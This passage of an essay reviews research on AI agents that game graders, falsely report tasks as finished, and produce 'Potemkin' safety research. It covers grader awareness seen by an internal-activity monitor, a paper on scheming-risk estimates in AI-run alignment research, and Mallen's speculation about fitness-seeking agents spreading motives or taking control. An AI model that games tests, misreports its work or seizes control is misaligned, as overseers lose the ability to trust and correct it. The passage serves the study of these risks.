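Companies have good reason to fix faults such as an agent claiming to have finished when it hasn't, which waste customers' time and make agents less useful for the companies' own research. Greenblatt expects this pressure to remove the faults that are easiest to notice and measure. He is more doubtful about the rest, because a company can't easily select against a fault that neither it nor its customers can see.

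Selection of this kind could also hide the problem. If developers keep rewarding flawed work in training but release only the models that behave well in use, they favour models that game the grader in training and stop afterwards. Some internal evidence supports this concern. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that early snapshots of Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about a grader. Yet Opus 4.8 took essentially no shortcuts in Gui's tests. Thinking about a grader isn't cheating, but we can't conclude from a model's good behaviour in use that its training rewarded the right things.

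More capable models may also have less need to cheat. In *SpecBench*, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests was smaller for stronger models. But people give stronger models harder work, and Greenblatt saw most of the problems near the limit of what the models could do. If tasks get harder as fast as models improve, the rate of cheating on a fixed benchmark could fall while users notice little improvement.

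A more basic objection is that many of these failures might be honest mistakes. A model might misunderstand a vague request, lose track of a long task, or fail to notice a flaw. Greenblatt accepts that skill and motive are hard to separate in many of his examples. His best evidence against the objection is that the agents often admitted a problem as soon as he asked. But a direct question prompts the model to look again, so it may have found the problem only then. One could test this by asking an agent, just before it writes its report, to list privately what remains undone. If the list were accurate but the report left those items out, lack of skill wouldn't explain why.

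### What is at stake in AI-run safety research

Several AI developers hope AI agents will do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. Results in this field are often hard to check, so agents that had learned to look successful could do particular damage. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such a research programme could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent tried to sabotage it.

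The paper describes a hypothetical sequence of agents, each of which helps to estimate the probability that its successor is "scheming", or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can safely measure this by giving the successor a chance to do serious harm and watching, so researchers must rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the network, and judge what the results imply. The paper calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

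Combining the results is another such task. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the successor is scheming, and ten studies all clear it. Each study would always clear a safe agent and would clear a scheming one 30% of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the successor is scheming falls to about one in 680,000. Now suppose the studies all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they would clear any agent if it were. The chance that the successor is scheming is then about one in 40. Treating these studies as independent would greatly understate the risk, even if every study were competent and honestly reported.

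Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI-run research, partly because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents with the same network and training are also likely to miss the same errors, and they could produce more work than anyone has time to read. In most sciences later results expose earlier mistakes, but here a mistake might not be exposed until a dangerous system has been released.

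The argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how often such errors would survive review. How strong it is depends on how much of the research is hard to check. Much of today's alignment work is writing code and running experiments, where some mistakes are easy to find.

Alex Mallen, also at Redwood Research, asks what would follow if the agents doing this work had more definite motives. Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. For example, an agent might want reward on its current task, want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want its developers to deploy it. Mallen considers these agents safer in several ways than schemers that want lasting power, partly because many would be easy to satisfy. An agent that cares only about its own current reward would also readily report another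 copy's misconduct, and its cheating would probably be noticeable at first.

Mallen thinks the most immediate danger is "Potemkin work", research that looks impressive but has little substance. It would probably harm safety research more than research on making AI more capable, because developers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable. AI could then keep getting more capable while safety research only appeared to keep up.

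Mallen speculates about three further dangers. An agent's motives might become more ambitious during long use and spread to other copies through shared memory. Someone else might win an agent over by offering it what it wants. A sufficiently powerful agent might take control from people because that was the most reliable way to secure its reward.

The best remedy depends on what the agent has learned. An agent that seeks reward mainly needs to learn what the new reward is, so Mallen suggests that a small amount of careful training, or even a truthful description of how its work will be graded, could quickly redirect it. An agent with a collection of loose habits might understand the description and still carry on as before. Redirecting either kind of agent would still require a grader that can recognise good safety research.
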